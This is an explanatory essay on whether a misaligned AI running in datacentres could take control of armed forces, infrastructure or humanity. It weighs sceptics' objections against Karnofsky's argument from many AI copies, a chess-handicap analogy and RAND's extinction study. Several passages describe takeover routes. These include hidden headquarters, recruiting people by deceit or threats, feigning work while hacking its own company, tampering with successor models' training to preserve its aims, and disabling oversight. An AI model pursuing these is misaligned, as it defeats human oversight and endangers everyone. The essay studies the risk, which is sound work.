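# Could an AI confined to datacentres take control of armed forces and infrastructure? The main objections and the replies

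## What a takeover requires and why critics doubt it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or a group of them, gains control of the world's key resources and decisions and humans cannot reverse it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the idea, which is about as old as computing. Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report finds that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

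An AI model is software running in a datacentre, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how it would come to direct the soldiers, substations and officials that make up armies, power grids and governments. Critics complain that these explanations lack detail. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction author, observes that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs".

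### The argument and its last step

The argument for expecting a takeover has four steps. First, companies build AI systems that can plan and act better than people. Second, some of these systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Third, a misaligned system has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any aim. Fourth, it has the means to take over.

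MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cover all this in a few paragraphs of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say little about how an AI would take control beyond suggesting that a scheming model could have copied itself many times and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. They leave the detail to others because, they say, the risk is already well discussed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer version of the argument in six premises, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* in order to attack it. There, the step about how an AI would take control is the claim that the problem "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity".

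Thorstad himself disputes the earlier steps. Small misalignments do happen. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. But overthrowing governments would take a far more severe misalignment, and Thorstad argues that nobody has shown why we should expect one. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Advocates must show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish this.

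The objections below concern only the last step. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a capable misaligned AI exists and has a reason to seek control, but deny that it could get it. Any conclusion about them therefore depends on those assumptions. If Thorstad is right, the question of whether an AI could take control is less pressing, but it still matters because people can also give an AI destructive aims on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some to try, as the creators of a program called ChaosGPT did shortly after the launch of GPT-4.

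### Intelligence without means of its own

An AI is power-limited if it has great cognitive ability but no physical means of its own, so it can act only through networks and people. "Power" here means influence over the world, not electricity.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that cognitive ability alone gives an AI very little power. A model can excel at mathematics or software engineering and have almost no influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki name five properties that help turn ability into consequences, and add weak safeguards as a further factor.

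Suppose a power company uses an AI to schedule maintenance. Capability is whether the AI could find a flaw in the software that runs the substations. Autonomy is whether it carries out its plans itself or hands them to an engineer. Access is whether its login opens the control system or only the calendar. Persistence is whether it keeps a memory and continues working between jobs. Strategic competence is whether it can foresee that the engineers will notice something odd and have another plan ready. Safeguards are weak if nobody reads the logs, or if the person who reads them cannot stop the AI.

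Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating these conditions as a checklist, because a system with little autonomy can still help a malicious user, and a single action can do lasting damage even if the system doesn't persist. They write an AI's potential for consequential action as a function of the five properties, g(C, A, X, P, S), where X is access. For a misaligned AI they add two variables, for how far its behaviour departs from what people intended and how weak the safeguards are. They don't specify the functions or give the variables a scale, so nobody can calculate a probability of takeover from them.

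The scheme is still useful for sorting objections. The objection that an AI has no hands is about access, while the objection that somebody must sign the order is about autonomy and safeguards. Greater intelligence overcomes these obstacles only if the AI can use it to gain access or get round the safeguards. Much of this depends on how people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report* singles out three features of the setting: how critical the systems are that the AI touches, what channels it can act through, and what it has permission to do. The power company decides all of these on the first day, but they can change later because operators expand an AI's role over time and some deployments let the AI obtain further resources.

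### Three families of objection

The physical objection is that software has no body and depends on hardware and energy. If a pump that cools the datacentre breaks, a person has to replace it, and if somebody cuts the electricity, the AI stops. The online essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) reports the bluntest version, that computers have no arms and legs and so cannot hurt anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that an AI can exert influence without a body, through software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite experiments in which language models selected and used software tools, but concede that these do not show that an AI could reliably operate critical infrastructure.

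That answers the blunt version of the objection, but not Kaveh's. Kaveh argues that building a machine civilisation would be slow because it means moving enormous amounts of material around the globe, and that somebody would probably notice the preparations for a coordinated worldwide attack. Kaveh thinks the scenario writers wrongly apply the idea of hacking to matter as well as computers, and assume that the smarter side always wins, as in chess. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes the other side and predicts that a vastly superhuman AI would defeat humanity with ordinary weapons such as drones and viruses. But even it treats killing people as less difficult than automating the economy so that the machines can carry on without human workers.

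The organisational objection is that institutions act through many people. A general who wants to occupy a city needs planners, drivers, mechanics, fuel suppliers and thousands of soldiers, any of whom can ask questions, stall or refuse. An AI that broke into the general's computer and forged the order would need them too. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues along similar lines that seizing "hard power" (military force) is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He criticises a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which AI companies hand more and more of their work to AI agents until a rogue group of agents controls the company and the development of later systems. By then governments and militaries may depend fully on those systems, and the agents can use that dependence to seize hard power.

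In Cotra's story, people have handed over the work to AI before it tries to take control, so few soldiers and mechanics are left to refuse. The disagreement is then about whether armed forces would ever let themselves become that dependent, which is more a question about human institutions than about AI. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* accepts that an AI would have to beat governments and militaries, but accuses doubters of "putting the human state on a pedestal". This is more an assertion than an argument, and it depends on the AI being vastly superhuman.

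The remaining objections concern human approval of consequential acts. A bank's software can prepare a transfer of fifty million dollars, but an officer must release it before the money moves. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot carry out the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Objections based on human approval rely on a single step, whereas the organisational objection relies on the large number of people involved.

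How much protection human approval provides depends on the reviewer. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without real scrutiny protects little. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes how approval could fail even if the AI deceives no one. A corporation keeps its AI strictly as an adviser, but the advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk a job by going against it. The AI then makes the decisions in practice, although humans still formally approve them all.

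### Disruption, control and extinction

A barrier that would keep an AI from ruling the world may do nothing to keep it from wrecking part of it. Taking control of a system requires keeping it working for the attacker's purposes, whereas disruption only requires stopping it. An attacker can stop the cranes at a container port by wiping its computers. But to have the port load cargo for him week after week, he needs working cranes, crews who turn up and customs officers who suspect nothing. The physical and organisational objections are therefore far stronger against control than against disruption.

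The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Sotala added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Disruption could reach that threshold, and Sotala points out that it could also lead to something worse, because a world in turmoil is less able to coordinate against the next AI that escapes.

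Loss of control is also distinct from extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) stresses that even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction, and that people might survive at the margins of a world they no longer run. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never repair, and the disempowerment of people who may be alive and even prosperous. Extinction is the hardest of these to bring about. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would not cause extinction if anyone survived, and people live scattered across the globe, some with little need of modern infrastructure. This scattering makes it harder to kill everyone, but it does not protect anyone against disempowerment.

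Other barriers also work against either extermination or AI rule, but not both. An AI that needs human workers to keep its power stations running has a strong reason not to exterminate them, but that need wouldn't discourage it from ruling them. Soldiers who would never take orders from a machine could stop it from taking over a government, but their loyalty wouldn't protect anyone from an engineered disease. Kaveh disputes the extinction scenario and Steckler disputes the military overthrow of governments, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

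Humans could also lose control without AI seizing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence as they hand work and decisions to AI. It is not obvious that any of the three families of objection applies here, because the people whose cooperation and approval were supposed to be needed for a takeover are handing over control themselves.

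### How strong an AI?

Both sides often argue about "AI" without saying how capable an AI they mean. For example, *Stuxnet, not Skynet* criticises the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for demanding a specific scenario, and answers him by describing a vastly superhuman adversary. A reader objected in the comments that Aaronson had been asking about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. At least three levels of capability need to be distinguished, because an objection that holds for one can fail for another.

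It is fair to object that today's AI systems could not carry out a long plan undetected, but the objection may not stay fair for long. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found early signs of the relevant abilities, such as deceiving overseers and disabling oversight in laboratory tests. It judged that these were not at levels that would enable loss of control, partly because AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks. In August the *Singapore Consensus* still judged current capabilities insufficient, but found growing evidence for each of the separate abilities. The February finding about longer tasks has since weakened. In November the evaluator METR reported that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Even Steckler, a sceptic, starts from AI agents that have escaped their closed test environments, hacked companies and probed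 government websites.

A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, is the opposite extreme. Objections that rely on the AI making mistakes, or on people outwitting it, have little force against it. Sotala remarks that discussions of superintelligence can simply assume that the AI is close to omnipotent, without asking how much ability a given attack would take. Kaveh rejects that assumption. He accepts that machines could surpass the best humans but denies that they could make freight cross an ocean faster, so his objection, if sound, applies to AI at every level of ability.

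A large population of AIs of roughly human ability lies between the two. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous before it is superintelligent, because it needs only the abilities that matter for the attack, perhaps in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. His example is a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. But that person is dangerous because of their authority, and a power-limited AI starts without any. Such AIs may be numerous, however, and an objection that holds for one talented hacker with no body and no official position might not hold for millions of them working together. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his argument that AIs could take over on such a population, starting with nothing but an internet connection.

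## Many human-level AIs with only an internet connection

Karnofsky set out the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves their motives for other essays and asks readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AIs that plan and do research about as well as humans do, and that these AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity.

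Earlier writers had mostly relied on superintelligence. Bostrom, for instance, imagines a system that can hack software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design cheap weapons that overpower any army. Karnofsky takes this seriously but doesn't want his argument to depend on it, because what such a system could do is so uncertain. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he tells anyone who doubts the idea of extreme intelligence to forget about it. His argument needs only a large number of human-level AIs, which is possible because developers can copy AIs but not people.

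### The argument from numbers

The argument starts with one AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends the developer has enough hardware to run a great many copies. The copies earn money to buy more hardware, and they look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Eventually there are billions of them, with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one. They secure a site where nobody can switch them off, and from there they build enough weapons, or disable and take over enough of everyone else's, to defeat the rest of the world.

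Karnofsky compares the AIs to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He argues that if we would worry about them, we should worry about the AIs. The comparison makes the AIs look safer than they are, because they run on servers in buildings that we own, not on a planet that we can't reach. This is why the argument needs the step about a safe site.

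Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies uses figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Dividing the first figure by the last gives:

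10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 320 million

The computing power used to train the model would therefore be enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, this is more than a thousand times the number of employees at Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

The result is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the hardware is. If training took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies for a year. If it took three months, they could do the same amount of work by running 1.3 billion copies for three months. The estimate also depends on how much computing a copy needs. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers instead reduces the number to about 30 million copies. (He notes that using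 her central assumptions throughout would raise his total, since she also expects training to take more computing.) In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he talks about a company gaining a million copies of its best researchers, and adds that the number varies with how much computing each AI uses to think.

Some readers of the essay asked who would pay to run the copies. A developer that had rented its hardware and spent its whole budget on training would have no money left to run them. The usual answer is that investors who funded a speculative project would surely pay as much again once it had worked, and this seems right to me commercially.

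Even 300 million copies would equal only about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. The argument therefore depends on growth after the first year, which means buying or renting chips in competition with everyone else, unless most of that growth comes from research into efficiency.

### Money, helpers and a safe site

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that to act outside a computer, such a population would first earn money through research and by trading on financial markets. It could buy many things without a body. A customer can rent servers from Amazon without visiting an office, and an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. For anything that needs a real person's signature or physical work, it would recruit people through deceit, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. It might also operate robots and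 military equipment remotely.

The AIs would still be vulnerable while most of them ran in a few places, because people could attack those places or cut them off. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need one or more headquarters, meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. He describes several ways to get one. A human ally could buy the land and rent the servers with money the AIs had made, so that the site looked like an ordinary business. The AIs could also stay where they were, break into their own company's systems, and pretend to do the company's work while doing their own. If armies had already handed them enough drones, they might defend a piece of territory openly, or make a deal with a government that would protect them.

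A headquarters could then grow as the AIs acquired more money and machines, and it might eventually be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs could also have several headquarters, some of them underground or hidden on other people's hardware.

Karnofsky expects all this to be easiest if companies have already spread AIs through the economy. But he does not think a cautious world that ran very few AIs would be safe either, because there would be plenty of computers for a single escaped AI to rent and fill with copies of itself. To an outsider, the operation might look like a small trading firm. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls an escape like this, where nobody releases the AI on purpose, "unintentional deployment". It also lists mechanisms by which an AI might gain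 power, including computing, money, human labour, social influence and the capacity to destroy things.

Carlsmith's list overlaps heavily with Karnofsky's story, but he pays more attention to how hard each item would be to get. An AI might hack, buy, rent or manufacture computing power, and these options differ greatly in difficulty. Renting is quick, but in an economy full of AI, many other customers will want the same chips. A factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars. The steps in Karnofsky's plan also vary in difficulty. People earn money and rent servers online every day, so a remote worker's skills are plausibly enough for those steps. Constructing military equipment at a hidden site is much harder, and Karnofsky covers it in a few lines of an appendix that he calls speculative.

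### Whether takeover is easy or hard

The essay also assumes that the AIs cooperate. Karnofsky uses this to dismiss the hope that many companies' AIs would keep one another in check, because if the AIs all side against humans, it doesn't matter who built them. But a small difference in aims might make two AIs rivals, and people could exploit the rivalry. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had moved some way towards this objection, guessing that the AIs' main obstacles to a takeover would be in coordinating with one another, especially across companies. He still thought humans would be in great trouble if almost all AIs attempted a takeover, even for different reasons.

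Karnofsky had also changed his account of how they would go about it. He said an AI of roughly human ability should at first be helpful and honest, give nobody a reason for alarm, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. But the developer will soon replace it with a newer model that may not share its aims, so it can't wait indefinitely. Karnofsky therefore expects such an AI to spend its effort on tampering with the training of its successors so that they turn out loyal to it. If it did cause open trouble, it would do so to help other AIs or to get a safe place of its own.

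In the same interview, he called a bioweapon one of the worst strategies open to an AI, because it would make everyone as angry and alert as possible and the AI still wouldn't control anything. In 2022, he had listed bioweapons among the things a headquarters might develop. The two positions are compatible, since a bioweapon might become useful late in a takeover, but his later account relies much less on secret weapons and much more on people handing over control.

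Karnofsky still thought technology mattered. Humans begin with nearly all the resources, and they are defending, which usually favours them. Better technology was the only thing he could think of that regularly lets a small attacker overcome both disadvantages. He called research and development the "human superpower", the reason people, rather than other animals, run the planet. He found it very hard to imagine AIs taking over while they remained worse at it than good human teams, as he judged they were in July 2025. The numbers argument therefore still depends on the claim that a huge increase in researchers would quickly produce decisive inventions.

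### Science, factories and testing

A critic had attacked that claim in a 2022 essay criticising Karnofsky, Cotra and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The critic points out that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, yet neither science nor the economy has clearly sped up. Nor did a sudden rise in population cause the Scientific Revolution to begin in Europe. The critic suspects that institutions matter more than headcount, and that progress in many fields is limited by the quantity and quality of the data that instruments can collect. New ideas also seem to depend on earlier groundwork, which would explain why several people so often make the same discovery at about the same time.

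Defenders of fast progress liked to cite AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, but the critic thinks this example is misleading. The program took much longer than a day to develop, and Go is a small, well-defined game in which both players see the whole board and the rules determine who has won. An AI scientist can't "research against itself" in the same way, because it can only find out whether it is right by experiment.

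Weapons are harder still, since someone has to make them. The critic says this requires precision factories, particular raw materials, repeated testing, and know-how that engineers get only by building the weapon. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI could email DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuade somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and so obtain a microscopic factory that builds deadly machines. The critic replies that the necessary science doesn't exist yet and would take years of laboratory work to develop. Even an AI with no interest in safety would have to test a weapon to be confident that it would work the first time. It would also have to do all this without anyone noticing the equipment, materials and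 specialists.

A reader replied point by point in a comment below the essay. The reader argues that more and better minds are surely a major factor in progress, though not the only one. In many industries, prices fall predictably as investment rises, and the reader sees AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a sign of what AI can do for science. The reader adds that if ideas have to accumulate, they would accumulate faster in a society of AIs that think and talk much faster than people, and that an AI doesn't need to learn science by playing against itself because it can start by imitating what people already do.

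The reader argues that intelligence and experiment can partly substitute for each other in developing weapons. Engineers build a familiar machine much faster than a new one, and players who know a video game perfectly finish it in a fraction of the usual time. A superintelligence might start with a great many well-chosen hypotheses and run only the experiments that best distinguish between them. It also has many technologies to choose from and needs only one that can be developed this way. The reader expects the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years, and guesses that the critic would say three to ten years.

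Those ranges overlap, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. I don't put much weight on the F-35 as a lower limit, because it shows how long one government programme took and is little guide to the fastest possible schedule. But the reader's best argument is about a superintelligence, and Karnofsky had promised to make his case without one. For human-level AIs, the years of building and testing look like a real obstacle, and they would have to keep their headquarters secret throughout. The obstacle matters much less if armies and factories have already put AIs in charge of their equipment.

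Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he thinks science has slowed because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones. Galileo could learn something new by rolling balls down a slope, whereas physicists now need enormous colliders. On this view, progress depends on how many researchers there are and how much others have already found, and a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would more than make up for the growing difficulty.

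A rough calculation shows how far this supports him. Suppose the number of researchers grew a hundredfold over seventy years while the pace of progress stayed constant, because the difficulty of the next discovery also grew a hundredfold, at a steady exponential rate *g* of ln(100)/70, or about 0.066 a year. If the number of researchers now jumps a hundredfold overnight and stays at that level, then after *t* years they will have made ln(1 + 100*gt*)/*g* years' worth of progress at the old pace. They make about thirty years' worth in the first year, but take fifteen years to reach seventy years' worth, because discoveries keep getting harder. A burst of this size could decide a war. But the calculation considers only the number of researchers, and most of the thirty years' progress disappears if they have to wait for a collider or an animal trial.

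### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested on a small scale how much material superior intelligence can make up for. The test was prompted by an analogy from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and concluded that there is no point in going into the details of how the amateur would lose. Chess players have long evened out such mismatches by starting the stronger player with some pieces missing.

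titotal estimates an own rating of about 1100 and gives the chess program Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. Ratings work so that every 400 points multiply the stronger side's odds by ten. The gap of 2,449 points therefore gives odds of about 10⁶·¹², or 1.3 million to one. With pieces missing from Stockfish's side, the results were very different.

| Stockfish plays without | Human's extra material | Human's win rate |
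|---|---|---|
| a rook | 14% | about 2% |
| two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| its queen | 30% | about 90% |

The method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual points scale, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, so the advantage has grown from 30 to 50 per cent and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less, because a rook begins in the corner and rarely matters until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that a rogue AI might face one of them if people discovered it early.

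Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses its moves as though the other side will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that a beginner would fall into, and its developers never trained it on positions that start without a queen. This objection turned out to be a good one. Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies, and then trained networks for particular handicaps, which proved much stronger. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions playing without a queen improved as they examined more positions per move, up to about 800, and then became worse because they drifted back towards the style of an ordinary engine. A new search method fixed this and gained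 about 150 rating points against people online.

Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost a blitz match to Leela by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, also offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that only one person did, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won by 20 points to 14.

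Slower games help the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event at which strong club players and masters had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, and Leela played without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. No human won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent. To play Leela evenly under these conditions, an opponent would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an international master. At blitz speed the same handicap is worth about 600 rating points less to the human. A player now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen, so an 1100-rated player is unlikely to repeat titotal's nine wins in ten.

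These figures probably overstate Leela's strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win at a given handicap get bored and move on, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they normally would. Titotal's general point still holds, since Leela does lose when the handicap is large enough, but the estimate of how large it must be has not held up. An opponent that had prepared for the handicap could overcome far more of it than Stockfish could, and people with more time to think could keep more of their advantage. If factory production set the pace of a real conflict, the conflict might resemble the slow games more than the fast ones.

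Chess leaves out most of what would matter in such a conflict. Both players see the whole board, and neither can hide, invent a new piece or persuade the other's pieces to change sides. titotal accepts that these differences favour the more intelligent party. However, an AI that people discover early is in a much worse position than a player missing a queen, because every army in the world would be against it and it would need human workers to keep its electricity on. A reader replied that a clever AI would not let anyone discover it early. I think the most important difference is the opportunity to practise. Leela's developers could train and adjust it over more than a million games against people, whereas a rogue AI that fails once may not get another attempt.

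### What has changed since 2022

Some of the critic's doubts about AI in research are out of date. AI's successes are no longer limited to closed games, though it was reasonable in 2022 to say that AlphaZero's success at Go proved little about open problems. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that month, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November they solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

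In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check the result. The local smoothing proof was in a form that a computer could check the day after the models found it. With a new alloy or engine, somebody has to make it and see whether it breaks. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can think of something new, but very little evidence that it could develop an aircraft like the F-35.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very fast once they had automated AI research. It then asks whether a vast supply of excellent workers would be enough to produce molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, as Cotra has predicted. It argues that researchers have thought hard about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Economic growth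 figures don't settle whether AIs could build a particular weapon, because an economy could grow enormously without producing it.

Epoch AI proposes that a few people pick a technology and define it exactly, make explicit assumptions about the AIs, and estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. They might assume, for example, that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip. The assumptions should also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they can operate. Engineers have made useful studies of this kind before, without assumptions about AI. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and left out the failures. It knows of only one public study that includes explicit assumptions about AI,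 Damon Binder's work on how fast an economy with plentiful robot labour could expand its solar power.

Nobody knows how a superintelligence would go about any of this, so Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build a given technology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, the two sides would at least know which further abilities they were arguing about. The test for Karnofsky's headquarters would be whether these AIs could build a specific weapon there, using equipment that a rented site could plausibly hold, in the months before somebody came to look.

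## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, uses numerical estimates to examine a more extreme question, whether an AI could kill everyone. All three were researchers at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Few people on either side of the debate have worked through such scenarios in detail. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its approach to safety, found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

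Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute the hypothesis by finding one convincing scenario. Failing to find one would not prove the hypothesis, since there might always be a scenario that nobody had thought of.

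The team took three familiar threats (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one to kill every human being, and what would get in its way. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried, but not whether it would try, which is the part of the argument that Thorstad disputes. They also did not estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, but Vermeer doubted that such figures help anyone to make policy.

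### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer and his colleagues supposed that an AI had somehow gained the ability to launch them all. They concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

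This result depends very little on how intelligent the AI is. A superintelligence that seized every existing warhead would face the same shortage, unless it built more.

Other experts are less confident that anyone would survive. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 global threats to health. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) notes that the likelihood of both remains low, and the RAND team called extinction from a single nuclear winter unlikely rather than impossible.

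Disease worried the RAND team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave one person in 10,000 alive, or more than 800,000 out of a world population of just over eight billion. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The survivors would be thinly spread, however. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them and most villages would have none, but a community that cut itself off in time would lose nobody.

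These isolated communities are the main obstacle in the disease scenario. The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 per cent, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But frightened people would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. By then, the pandemic would have killed many of the workers who kept its datacentres running. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not tell whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but said "we cannot rule out the possibility".

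The team called the climate scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move to wherever was still habitable, even the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of these, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth where humans could live.

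This falsification is odd because the team also found it unclear what AI would contribute. The calculation shows that enough gas would kill everyone, but not that software in a datacentre could get anyone to make it. Production on that scale would need many chemical plants, along with raw materials, transport and workers, and the AI would have to hide it all from international monitoring.

Assessing each method separately may make extinction look harder than it would be. An attacker could combine several methods, so no single one would have to reach everybody, and the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer and his colleagues acknowledge both points but still conclude that none of the scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless a person or an AI intended it.

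### The four requirements

The team identified four things that an AI would need, and concluded that its attempt would fail if any of them were missing.

To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as its objective. An AI that killed people only because they were in its way would have little reason to hunt down the last few thousand on remote islands. The best-known counterexample is the thought experiment in which an AI exterminates humanity without aiming to, by turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories, but an AI able to do that would already control the planet.

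An AI would also need control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. Launching a nuclear weapon, for instance, depends on people and procedures as well as computers. The team thought that using disease would require either human helpers or robots capable of a wide range of tasks.

The AI would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. That time varies greatly between the scenarios. A nuclear attack would be obvious within minutes but might already be over by then. The greenhouse gases would take a long time to make and release, and anyone who measured the air could discover them.

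Finally, the AI would have to survive without human support. Killing everyone would take further work after society had begun to collapse, which an AI without electricity couldn't do. Whether machines could keep themselves running is a large, separate question.

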